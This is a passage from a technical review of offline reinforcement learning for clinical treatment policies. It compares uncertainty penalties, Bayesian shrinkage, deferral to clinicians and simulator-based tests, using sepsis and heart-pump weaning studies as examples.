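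Jin and colleagues explain the result by splitting the loss into parts, one of which comes from errors along the learned policy's own path. Unbiased errors there would average out if the policy did not depend on the data. But the same records produce both the errors and the policy, so the policy tends to choose treatments whose benefits are overestimated. They call this *spurious correlation*. A valid penalty removes its contribution to the limit on the loss, leaving uncertainty along the best policy's path. For linear models, they prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and decisions.

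The guarantee is useful only if the records cover the states and treatments that arise under the best policy. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) rank such coverage conditions by strength in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. The strongest, uniform coverage, requires every reachable combination of state and treatment to occur with some minimum probability. With 750 states and 25 treatments, that minimum can't exceed 1 in 18,750. The weakest, single-policy coverage, requires only the combinations that one best policy would use. Yin and colleagues consider this arguably the least one can assume and still learn the best policy's value accurately.

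Standard guarantees for unpenalised methods require data covering every policy the algorithm might learn, which can be impossible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With 25 treatments and 18 decisions, there are about 10²⁵ sequences, so no hospital could record them all. Pessimism requires records of only one good sequence, which need not be known in advance.

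These results are most precise for problems with a finite table of states. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp, complete guarantees still exist only in relatively basic settings. A policy built on 750 patient clusters is closer to those settings than one built on a neural network.

### When the guarantee fails

If doctors rarely give the best treatment, the guarantee allows a large loss. Researchers measure this by dividing how often the best policy would use each combination of state and treatment by how often that combination occurs in the records, then taking the largest ratio. If the best policy gives a treatment in 20% of decisions and doctors gave it in 0.2%, the largest ratio is at least 100. The usual guarantees then need about 100 times as many records as they would if doctors had followed the best policy. If doctors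 never gave the treatment, the ratio is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. For example, researchers could assume that benefit changes linearly with dose and estimate the effect of a missing dose from records of other doses, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being right.

Pessimism also treats the two possible mistakes unequally. Suppose the records fix the value of a common treatment at 6 and show only that a rare one is worth between 2 and 10. A pessimistic method compares 6 with 2 and selects the common treatment, which gives up 4 points if the rare one is worth 10. Selecting the rare one would also lose 4 points if it is worth 2. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a similar case, in which choosing at random between two options halves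 the worst possible regret (the loss compared with the best option). The most pessimistic choice therefore doesn't always minimise the worst possible regret, although a hospital would not normally choose treatments at random outside a trial.

The guarantee can also fail because the uncertainty estimate isn't a valid bound. Jin and colleagues assume that, for a given state and treatment, the recorded outcomes follow the same process as outcomes under the policy. Doctors can break this assumption by acting on something the record leaves out, such as how frail a patient looks. More records then shrink the penalty without removing the error, as with the narrow but wrongly centred posterior described earlier.

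An ensemble's disagreement can also fail to reflect missing data. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, adapted the ensemble method of Festor and colleagues to evaluate a fixed policy and tested it on a small grid world. By the end of training, the models disagreed little for every amount of data, even with only 25 recorded moves in a grid with 80 possible transitions. The models had trained in a simulated world that treated the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities, so their disagreement reflected unfinished training rather than missing data. A penalty based on this disagreement would have almost no effect.

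Some penalties don't shrink with more data, so they can permanently reduce expected benefit. Buckman and colleagues examine penalties based on how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the recorded policy. Even with unlimited records, these may never lead to the best policy. In their version, a degree of pessimism of $1-\gamma$ or more reduces the algorithm to imitation, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a setting of 0.01 is enough. An uncertainty penalty shrinks as evidence accumulates. It can also help the algorithm distinguish a few expert decisions from many random ones, whereas plain imitation would copy the random ones.

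### Correcting the estimates without a penalty

Another way to correct overestimates is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here describes how much treatments usually differ. This is called *shrinkage*, because the posterior mean is closer to the prior mean than the estimate was. For a normal prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, an estimate $x$ with standard error $\sigma$ becomes

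$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

Treatments A and B from the ensemble example have estimates of 10 and 9, with standard deviations of 4 and 1.5. Suppose we treat those standard deviations as standard errors, and that the values of treatments in this state have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 9 |
| Standard error | 4 | 1.5 |
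| Weight on the estimate | 4/20 = 0.20 | 4/6.25 = 0.64 |
| Posterior mean | 6.8 | 7.92 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 1.8 | 1.2 |

B now has the higher expected value, so a risk-neutral system would recommend it. Shrinkage lowered A by 3.2 points, or 0.8 standard errors, and B by 1.08 points, or 0.72 standard errors. A penalty with λ of about 0.75 would have had nearly the same effect. A moderate penalty can therefore raise expected benefit by approximating the effect of a prior that the designer left out.

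The result depends on the prior. A would come out ahead again if $\tau$ were above about 6.2, but that would be an unusually wide spread, with treatments for the same kind of patient typically differing by more than 20 percentage points of survival. The prior mean matters too. A designer who believes that doctors avoid rare treatments for good reason could give those treatments a lower prior mean.

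Shrinkage and penalties can rank treatments differently when their estimates are below average. Suppose one treatment has an estimated benefit of 2 with a standard error of 4, and another has an estimated benefit of 4 with a standard error of 1.5. With a normal prior of mean 6 and standard deviation 2 for both, the posterior means are 5.2 and 4.72, so shrinkage ranks the more uncertain treatment first. A penalty on the original estimates would put it further behind. Shrinkage raises its estimate more because a bad result from a few patients is weak evidence that a treatment is worse than average.

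If the posterior means are correct, they need no further correction for selection. Among all treatments with a posterior mean of 8, the true values average 8, and this also holds among those that ranked highest. Any penalty that changes the choice lowers expected benefit by the difference between the two posterior means. Suppose the estimates are 14 and 8, with standard errors of 4 and 1.5 as before. The posterior means are 7.6 and 7.28, so the system should recommend the more uncertain treatment if expected benefit is all that matters. Subtracting one posterior standard deviation reverses the order and lowers expected benefit by 0.32 points, or about one percentage point of survival.

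### A sepsis policy that maximises expected value

Valdettaro and Faisal follow this approach for whole policies and apply it to sepsis. They argue that planning for the worst case often makes a policy too cautious, so they maximise the posterior expected value instead. Their algorithm averages the policy's exact value over a set of the posterior draws of transition probabilities described earlier, adjusts the policy's treatment probabilities slightly to raise that average, and repeats with new draws.

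A simpler method would average the transition probabilities first and find the best policy for that average. This can give a different answer, because a policy's value doesn't change in proportion to the probabilities. Valdettaro and Faisal illustrate this with a casino game that costs 1 per round and pays 10 for a win. The game is equally likely to pay on the first play or to never pay. A player with no memory of earlier rounds loses 45.55 on average by always playing and, by the paper's formula, 1 by never playing. A player who plays each round with a probability of about 69% gains 1.34 on average, usually winning if the game pays and eventually stopping if it doesn't. A doctor would remember that a treatment had failed, but this method's policies depend only on the current state.

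Valdettaro and Faisal also tested the method on small random environments, 250 for each amount of data. With few records, it beat policies that treated recorded frequencies as the true probabilities or used average probabilities. With many records, it was sometimes slightly worse than the policy based on averages. They drew the environments from a known prior, which favours a Bayesian method, but nobody knows the right prior for hospital patients.

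The sepsis application used the AI Clinician's set-up on MIMIC-III, with 752 states (including recovery and death) and 25 treatments. The reward was 1 for recovery and 0 for death, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a state's value was approximately the probability of survival. Valdettaro and Faisal kept a minimum of five records for each treatment in a state, so the most poorly supported treatments were already excluded.

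Their first prior treated all 752 next states as equally likely. Its strength, chosen to fit the data, was 0.072 imaginary patients per next state, or about 54 for each treatment in each state. For a treatment with five real records, the prior supplied more than 90% of the prediction. In one very sick state, this gave an implausibly high value to a treatment that doctors had tried only a few times, always with bad results. The imaginary patients far outnumbered the real ones and were spread evenly across all next states, including recovery.

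They then switched to a deliberately cautious prior, which allowed only death and the next states seen in the records, and added one imaginary patient to each. If five recorded patients went to five different states and none died, the estimated probability of death at that step is still 1/11, or 9%. With 1,000 records spread over 100 states, again with no deaths, it would be below 0.1%. This prior acts much like an uncertainty penalty, since it lowers the value of rarely tried treatments and its effect shrinks as records accumulate.

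Under the cautious model, the new policy's value was about 2.1% higher on average across states than the original AI Clinician policy's, and 17.8% higher in the state with the largest gain. These figures don't show that more patients would survive, because the method maximised the same posterior value that Valdettaro and Faisal used to compare the policies. They also acknowledge that both the policy and its estimated value are sensitive to the prior. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of method matters with this amount of data.

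Maximising expected value is the right aim for a hospital that wants as many patients as possible to survive, and a large λ can work against that aim. But in this case the calculation gave sensible results only after the researchers made the prior pessimistic. The guarantee for pessimism needs valid error bounds but no prior, which helps when nobody can agree on one.

### Accepting less benefit for less risk

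Suppose now that 10 and 9 are the correct posterior means for A and B, with posterior standard deviations of 4 and 1.5. Expected survival is 83% with A and 80% with B, so preferring B requires a reason other than expected survival.

Risk aversion gives little reason to prefer treatment B for a single patient. If only survival matters, the estimated survival probabilities of 83.3% for A and 80% for B already account for the uncertainty. The uncertainty matters more to a hospital that treats many patients the same way, because an error about A would affect all of them. Among 1,000 patients, A would save 833 on average (standard deviation about 134) and B would save 800 (about 52). A hospital could reasonably prefer B to avoid the worst results, but it would expect 33 fewer survivors.

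A penalty can also be justified if the hospital considers a death caused by abandoning the usual treatment worse than a death caused by keeping it. Suppose B is the usual treatment and the errors for A and B are independent. There is then a 59% chance that A is better. Switching to A has an average gain of 2.25 points and an average loss of 1.25, counting cases with no gain or no loss as zero. The hospital should therefore keep B if it gives harm from switching more than 1.8 times the weight of an equal gain. Whether it should do so is an ethical question that can't be settled from the records.

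If A were the usual treatment, the same asymmetry would favour keeping A, but an uncertainty penalty would still favour B because it does not depend on which treatment is usual.

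## Deferring to the clinician or offering several options

A penalty responds to uncertainty by changing the recommendation. A system can also use the same uncertainty estimate to decide when to ask a doctor, which treatments to list as alternatives, or when to fall back on usual practice. Treatments A and B from the ensemble example show how these approaches differ. The five models' estimates average 10 for A, with a standard deviation of 4, and 9 for B, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose doctors usually give B. A system recommends A without a penalty and B with a penalty weight of 1.

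### Asking an expert

The 2025 system of Qin and colleagues has no uncertainty penalty. It selects the treatment with the highest ensemble mean and uses the coefficient of variation only to decide when to query an expert. It sends a query when the tanh of any treatment's coefficient of variation exceeds 0.2. Tanh barely changes small numbers, so this happens when a treatment's standard deviation exceeds about 20% of its mean. Treatment A's coefficient of variation is 0.40, which tanh reduces to 0.38, so the system would query this case.

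Because the rule covers every treatment, it can trigger a query about one that nobody would choose. Suppose the models agreed closely about A and B but gave a third treatment a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Its coefficient of variation of 0.5 would trigger a query, even though it is at least seven points behind. With 25 doses, many of them rare, this could happen often. Querying only when the models disagreed about which treatment was best would avoid this problem.

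The patient may also be treated before the doctor answers a query. The system stores uncertain cases until it has enough of them, then sends the doctor a varied batch and uses the answers to update its networks, which may help later patients. A dangerously low oxygen level is an exception, because it forces a conservative treatment and a query.

Qin and colleagues first tested the system on simulated patients with ten measurements and five possible treatments. After 1,000 steps, they made the incoming patients about 22 years older. The system queried on 13.1% of steps, while four other learning algorithms with the same threshold queried on between 13.7% and 20.8%. Although it queried least, the system ended with the most labelled cases, 1,620, compared with 800 for conservative Q-learning, which queried most. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that all methods saw the same sequence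 of steps.

Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, added the records of 587 patients with ovarian cancer, who had received 47 different treatment combinations. The query rate rose to 39.9%, compared with 41.2% to 57.4% for the other algorithms. The paper describes its advantage as 15.5% to 37.0% fewer queries, but on the cancer data the reduction relative to conservative Q-learning was only about 3%. A low query rate also does not show that the uncertainty estimate is good, because five networks that share an error will not trigger a query.

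Every method passed the safety checks in 100% of online steps on both datasets, so these tests can't show that querying makes treatment safer. In the simulator, the checks covered vital signs and contraindications. For the cancer data, the listed checks were that the tumour's stage and status were valid and that the patient was aged 18 to 90 and reasonably fit. These are facts about the patient, so a policy could recommend any drug and still pass.

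In the 2026 experiments, a pre-trained outcome model stood in for the expert and supplied a reward for each queried step. The query rates therefore indicate how often the system would interrupt doctors, but not whether doctors' answers would improve treatment. Specialists who reviewed the system's reports said it flagged ambiguous cases appropriately, but the paper gives no figures for this.

### Listing the treatments that the data don't rule out

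In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) present a method that shows the doctor a range of treatments. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states, and combined five levels of fluid with six of vasopressor to give 30 actions. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death.

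To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the patients with replacement 100 times and learned a new table of Q-values each time. The system recommends the action with the highest value in each state. A rank-sum test then checks whether the 100 values of each other action tend to be lower than those of the recommended one. The system rejects an action if its values are significantly lower at 99% confidence, after correcting for the number of comparisons. It accepts the rest and separately marks any action that doctors never took in that state.

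The system rejected 69.9% of the treatments that doctors had given. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for reducing the patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour step, the figure fell to 64.0%. Neither figure is a rate of medical error, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor with better information than the model could achieve better outcomes even though the calculated value of the doctors' policy is lower.

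The test also makes rejection too easy. The spread of the 100 values already represents the uncertainty from limited data, but the rank-sum test treats each value as an independent observation. If the values for A and B followed bell curves with the means and standard deviations given above, the test would usually keep B on the list with 100 resamples, but would almost certainly reject it with 1,000 resamples of the same patients. Yet the difference between A and B is only 1 point, with a standard deviation of 4.3 if their errors are independent, so the data provide very little evidence about which is better.

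Testing the difference directly would fix this and accept both A and B, but it would also accept treatments that are probably much worse. Suppose a third treatment has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. Its estimated survival is 57%, compared with 83% for A. The gap of 8 points is only 1.25 times the gap's standard deviation of 6.4, so the test would not reject the treatment at 99% confidence. Treatments with less data are harder to reject. The test therefore accepts any treatment that the data have not shown to be worse than the recommended one, even if they have not shown it to be safe.

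Liu and colleagues see a longer list as an advantage when the recommended treatment is uncertain, because it gives the doctor more discretion. But a doctor could easily read "accepted" as an endorsement. Listing each treatment with its estimated survival and number of records would make that mistake less likely.

Resampling can also miss uncertainty altogether. Suppose only three patients received a treatment as their last decision and all three survived. Nearly every resample includes at least one of them and so estimates 100% survival. The treatment then looks excellent and almost certain, although a treatment that saves only half of patients would produce three survivors in a row one time in eight. Without a minimum number of records, the system could recommend it over a well-studied treatment that saves 80%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot detect coincidental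 associations in the training data. They also found that mixing sicker and healthier patients in one state biases the policy towards too little treatment, which resampling cannot reveal either.

### Falling back on usual practice

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies separately. One learns from rewards and the other imitates the recorded behaviour. At each decision, the system uses the learned action $a_{\text{RL}}$ if

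$$Q_{\text{med}}(s,a_{\text{RL}}) - f\,\sigma(s,a_{\text{RL}}) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{med}}(s,a_{\text{im}})$$

and otherwise uses the imitation policy's action $a_{\text{im}}$. $Q_{\text{med}}$ is the median of the ensemble's Q-values, σ is their standard deviation, and $f$ acts as the penalty weight.

In the example, the learned policy proposes A, with a median of 10, and the imitation policy proposes B, with a median of 9. The system falls back on B when $f$ exceeds 0.25. The ordinary penalised score switches to B only when λ exceeds 0.4, because it penalises B as well. If doctors usually gave A and the learned policy proposed B, the fallback rule would keep A at any weight, but an ordinary penalty would not.

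This protection depends on usual practice being well established. In a state with few records, the imitation policy's estimate of usual practice is also uncertain, and the rule doesn't penalise the policy's choice for that uncertainty.

Neggatu and colleagues set $f$ from the data:

$$f = m\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\alpha/\sigma_D}\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of total reward across the recorded episodes, divided by the maximum reward, and $m$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The penalty is heavier when the episodes all have similar rewards, on the assumption that the recorded behaviour was narrow. Replacing $f$ with a constant lowered the score on five of six datasets.

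In a hospital, the formula would measure mortality instead of how much treatment varied. With rewards of +15 and −15, $\sigma_D$ is 1.0 if half of patients survive and 0.44 if 95% do. If every doctor in a unit followed the same protocol and half the patients died, the unit's data would appear very diverse.

The tests used 12 simulated running, hopping and walking datasets and six maze datasets from D4RL, none of them medical. The table gives scores for some of these datasets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

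| Dataset | Learned policy | Imitation policy | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, mixed-quality data | 87.9 | 23.5 | 86.9 |
| Walking, expert data | 26.7 | 108.2 | 105.4 |
| Hopping, expert data | 5.3 | 110.6 | 37.8 |
| Large maze | 0 | 0 | 41 |

Switching usually performed nearly as well as the better of the two policies, and in the large maze it succeeded where both failed. On the expert hopping data, it scored far below plain imitation because the networks were overconfident about actions outside the narrow range that the data covered. Records from doctors who mostly follow the same guidelines may well be similarly narrow.

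The results also give no reason to prefer switching over caution during training. The learned policy already came from a pessimistic ensemble, so the switching rule added further caution. TD3-BC-N, which combines a pessimistic ensemble with imitation during training, had a better average rank than the switching method on both groups of tasks. Neggatu and colleagues point out that they used the same settings for every maze, whereas TD3-BC-N's developers tuned it for each type of maze.

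### Expected benefit compared with a penalty

Asking a doctor or listing both treatments keeps A available, but whether this preserves more expected benefit than a penalty depends on which treatment the patient then receives. The table shows the expected benefit both if the estimates for A and B are correct on average and after the shrinkage described earlier, which lowered A's estimate to 6.8 and B's to 7.9.

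| Approach | Estimates correct on average | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean (A) | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 (B) | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Fallback with $f$ = 1 (B) | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| List both, doctor picks at random | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Query, doctor gives the usual treatment (B) | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Query, doctor always knows which is better | 11.3 | 8.3 |

If the doctor would give the usual treatment anyway, asking them leads to the same treatment as the penalty and takes up their time. Asking helps only if the doctor has information about this patient that the model lacks. If the doctor is equally likely to identify the better treatment whether the difference between treatments is large or small, they must be right about 64% of the time in the first column and 79% in the second to beat the best automatic choice.

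Doctors may well have such knowledge. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes deferral for cases where the records omit factors that affected both treatment and outcome. But an ensemble's disagreement doesn't show where the doctor has better information, so deferring based on it can send the doctor the wrong cases.

A better deferral rule would compare the policy with the person who would take over. The rule in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) hands over the decision when

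$$P\bigl(V_{\text{policy}} < V_{\text{clinician}} - c\bigr) > \tau$$

where $c$ is the cost of deferring and $\tau$ is a limit on the probability of a worse outcome. If the policy would give A and the doctor B, the probability is 41% when deferral is free and 32% when it costs one point. With a limit of 35%, the system would defer only in the first case. The rule also compares handing over now with handing over one step later, so it can involve the doctor before the patient reaches a dangerous state.

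*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) similarly defines the loss from deferring as the expert's error plus a consultation fee. In the table's first column, deferring to even a perfectly informed doctor gains only 1.25 points over giving A, so deferring is not worthwhile if the fee exceeds that.

Studies of deferral often measure only part of this trade-off. The method in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) withholds a recommendation when the plausible range for a treatment's effect includes zero. It would withhold one here, because the 95% range for A minus B runs from about −7 to 9. On a benchmark dataset, the error rate fell as the method withheld more recommendations. The experiment only simulated deferral to an expert, so it doesn't show how well a doctor would have handled the deferred cases.

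### Workload and reliance

At the 39.9% query rate from the cancer data, doctors in a 20-bed intensive care unit would receive about 48 queries a day with decisions every four hours, and about 190 with hourly decisions. Even at the simulator's 13.1% rate, they would receive about 16 a day with four-hour steps. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to experts who can be overloaded, where feedback arrives late and only for deferred cases. A late answer is of little use in septic shock, where the patient's condition can change within the hour.

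Listing options adds less work, but how doctors would use the list is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about what an autonomous prescribing system should display when it passes a case to them. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the model had seen too few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. Liu and colleagues' list addresses the second situation, where far fewer prescribers wanted the options. The survey measured preferences, not the quality of the resulting decisions.

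Withholding advice can change what clinicians do. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made decisions alone, with all of a model's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from following bad advice but increased false negatives. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, says that clinicians who knew the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all. Those who knew it had abstained may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses, with some deliberate errors, to choose which predictions to withhold, whereas a real system would have only its own uncertainty estimate.

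A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies that tested telling clinicians how certain an AI system was. In one, the information improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the system expressed high certainty. In the other, explanations helped experts when a recommendation had low certainty but did not help non-experts.

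Doctors may also ignore the advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, found that participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the system's correct answer only 10% of the time. Participants who were right when the system was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time. If intensive care doctors behaved similarly, recommending B instead of A would often make no difference to the patient. Other doctors may trust a system too much. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 set of experiments, found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted a system's suggestions.

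Deferral also leaves doctors without advice when they may need it most, since the sickest patients tend to have the fewest comparable records. Deferral helps most when people do well on the cases where a model does badly, but people and models often do badly on the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with non-clinicians in which showing the system's confidence did not improve decisions for this reason. But doctors may not want advice in such cases. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians in which 75% said they would trust an AI system for a stable ward patient, but only 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

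## Tests on simulated patients

In a simulator, researchers can treat the same patients twice, once with a penalised policy and once without, which a hospital can't do. They generate records from simulated doctors, train the algorithm on those records alone, and then run the learned policy on new simulated patients to measure its value directly.

The researcher can also retrain the policy with a penalty weight of zero, change nothing else, and measure how much the penalty raised or lowered the expected benefit. Removing one part of a method to measure its effect is called an *ablation*. Without one, the researcher cannot tell whether a penalised method beat its rivals because of the penalty or because of its network, reward or tuning.

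### What a simulator inherits from the records

Many simulators are models trained on hospital records, so they have the same gaps as the policies tested on them. For example, a simulator fitted to the nine patients who received the high vasopressor dose, seven of whom survived, would let about 78% of simulated patients survive after that dose. A policy that chose it would score 8.3, while a penalised policy that kept to the moderate dose would score 6. The penalty would appear to lower the score by 2.3 points, even if the high survival rate were due to chance and the dose were actually harmful. Fitting the simulator to different patients from those in the policy's training data makes its errors independent of the policy's, but it can't provide records of a dose that doctors never gave.

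Physiological equations can fill some of these gaps. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines simple equations with a neural network that corrects them, and fits a separate model to each patient's records in MIMIC-III. If a patient never received a vasopressor, the simulated response to one depends on the equations and on how the network extrapolates. MedGym can also generate its own training records, so a researcher could choose which treatments the simulated doctors avoid and still measure their effects in the simulator.

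A model trained on a simulator can learn the simulator's errors. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) describes a diabetes simulator in which blood glucose never levels off after a meal, and suggests that this may explain the behaviour of a model trained on it.

### POLAR and the effect of the penalty weight

In *POLAR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of penalty weights in their own simulation. Their method learns a model of how patients change after each treatment and, as in the penalised reward described earlier, subtracts $c\,\Gamma_k(h,a)$ from the reward at each decision $k$. Here $h$ is the patient's history so far, $a$ is the treatment, $c$ is the penalty weight, and $\Gamma_k$ is an upper limit on the error in the predicted distribution of the next state. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and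 true probabilities, and can be at most 2. If the model predicts that 80% of patients will improve and the true figure is 70%, the error is 0.1 for improving plus 0.1 for not improving, or 0.2.

The guarantee resembles that of Jin and colleagues, but with an added error from stopping training after a finite number of rounds. For linear models, the number of patients needed grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions and with the inverse square of the permitted loss. Going from three decisions to 18 therefore requires about 1,300 times as many patients. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

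In the simulation, two numbers described each patient, and a doctor chose three times between two treatments. The doctors chose the better treatment with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55. Zhang and colleagues generated records of 50 to 20,000 patients, tried weights of 0, 5, 10, 50 and 100, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Probability that doctors chose the better treatment | Effect of the penalty |
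|---|---|
| 0.95 | Every non-zero weight beat a weight of zero, for every number of patients |
| 0.75 (200 patients) | A weight of 50 did best; zero did worse, and 100 was too cautious |
| 0.55 | Weights of 0, 5 and 10 did best; 50 and 100 lost benefit, especially with few patients |

The same weight of 50 was therefore the best choice in one set of records and harmful in another. The theory doesn't resolve this because its guarantee sets $c$ to the size of the largest reward still obtainable, which is about 40 in this simulation whatever the doctors do. With many patients, the choice of weight mattered less because $\Gamma_k$ shrinks as records accumulate. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar dependence on coverage in their simulation with a hand-set constant.

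These results are direct evidence that a penalty can raise expected benefit, since the versions with and without it are otherwise identical. But the simulated doctors always favoured the better treatment, so the rarer treatment was always the worse one. With 50 patients and a 0.95 probability of choosing the better treatment, each decision had on average only two or three records of the worse one. A lucky result among them could mislead an unpenalised policy, so a penalty should help. The simulation did not include doctors who usually choose the worse treatment, the case in which a penalty would be expected to do the most harm.

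POLAR also beat five other methods, including *MOPO* (2020), an earlier model-based method that penalises uncertainty. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the penalty's effect. MOPO uses one model of patient change for all three decisions, although the simulated patients change differently at each decision. Ordinary Q-learning improved steadily with more data and roughly matched POLAR at 100,000 patients.

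Zhang and colleagues tested a model of the wrong form by fitting a Gaussian process to the simulation's linear data. POLAR still performed best, and the weights kept the same order. This is a mild test, because a Gaussian process can approximate a straight line closely. Fitting a linear model to curved data would have been a harder test.

They also applied POLAR to the first three decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with 25 dose combinations and a SOFA-based reward, as in Zhou and colleagues' study. Across 200 random splits into training and test patients, penalty weights of 5, 10 and 20 gave higher estimated values than a weight of zero. A weight of 20 gave the highest estimate, and 50 was too heavy. The pattern matches the simulation, but these values are importance-sampling estimates, so the policies' true values are unknown.

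At the first decision, ordinary Q-learning recommended vasopressor doses that Zhang and colleagues consider dangerously high. POLAR with a weight of 20 started with lower doses and increased them later, as doctors did. Zhang and colleagues didn't show the doses that POLAR recommends with a weight of zero, so the penalty may not have caused the difference.

### Hiding a variable from the algorithm

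In POLAR's simulation, doctors act only on information that is also available to the algorithm. A simulator can instead give doctors information that the records omit. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) studied a penalty for cases where doctors have such information in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*.

Suppose half of patients received a high dose and 70% of them survived, while the other half received a low dose and 60% survived. If doctors chose at random, the high dose is better. But they may have given the high dose to every robust patient and the low dose to every frail one, without recording frailty. Suppose that only 30% of frail patients would survive the high dose and 80% of robust patients would survive the low one. The same records then have the opposite implication:

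| | Survival if everyone gets the high dose | Survival if everyone gets the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors chose at random | 70% | 60% |
| Doctors chose by frailty | 50% | 70% |

More records of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, so a penalty on an ensemble's disagreement would not help.

Pace and colleagues train several models that each include a hidden variable and are meant to fit the records about equally well. They call the variance of the Q-values across these models *delphic uncertainty*, and subtract λ times this variance from the training target of conservative Q-learning. The penalty also applies to recorded treatments, and can be large even for a treatment with thousands of records.

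Pace and colleagues report that the method improved learned policies on a simulated sepsis task. They trained models for only some of the possible explanations, using different architectures and prior assumptions, so the method can still fail on real data if none of the models resembles how doctors chose.

### CORMPO and weaning patients from a heart pump

Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, argue that standard uncertainty penalties become too conservative and unstable in their setting. They studied patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to the organs. A small pump supports the heart, and doctors gradually turn it down as the patient recovers. The policy chooses one of eight pump levels every hour.

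The records covered 379 patients for an average of 65.5 hours each. Tumay and colleagues used them to train a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a patient. The twin is a neural network that uses the chosen pump level and 12 measurements from the past hour to predict the measurements for the next hour.

Their objection to the usual penalty is that it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so it also penalises well-recorded states in which patients' responses vary widely. Their method, CORMPO, penalises low data density instead:

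$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\bigl[\tau - \log \hat p(s,a)\bigr]$$

The estimated density $\hat p(s,a)$ is high when the records contain many similar patients at the same pump level. The threshold $\tau$ separates familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. When the density is above $\tau$, the bracket is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. With λ = 0.08, one of the weights used, a choice with nine times the density of another gains about 0.18 points per step over the other, even if both have ample records. Rewards range only from −2 to 2, so this difference noticeably favours common practice.

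The threshold also keeps some of the penalty in place as data accumulate. For the patient records, Tumay and colleagues set it at the 35th percentile of density, so roughly a third of recorded steps would count as unfamiliar however many patients the hospital treated.

#### Where the 28% and 82.6% come from

Tumay and colleagues report that CORMPO raised reward by 28% and improved clinical metrics by 82.6%. The 28% refers to policies trained on the patient records and scored in the digital twin. CORMPO's average reward there was 0.687, compared with 0.530 for the best competing algorithm, SVR, which makes the increase closer to 30%. The reward summarises blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility (how strongly the pressure rises and falls with each beat) over six simulated hours. It doesn't measure survival or successful removal of the pump.

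The 82.6% refers to a single metric on noiseless synthetic data, generated by running an expert policy in the twin. This metric, the action change penalty, adds up abrupt changes in pump level. CORMPO scored 0.285 and MOPO scored 1.907. But CORMPO was trained with the same metric subtracted from its reward (reward shaping), so the improvement is not evidence for the density penalty. The other clinical metric rewards turning the pump down while the patient is stable. On the patient records, CORMPO scored 0.173 on this metric, while a policy that only imitated doctors scored 0.345.

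#### Comparing penalties

Comparing two of Tumay and colleagues' baselines isolates the uncertainty penalty more closely. MBPO is a model-based algorithm with no penalty, and MOPO adds an uncertainty penalty to the same approach. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with the spread the paper reports.

| Training data | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO (uncertainty penalty) | CORMPO (density penalty) |
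|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.108 ± 0.028 | 1.059 ± 0.113 | 1.224 ± 0.105 |
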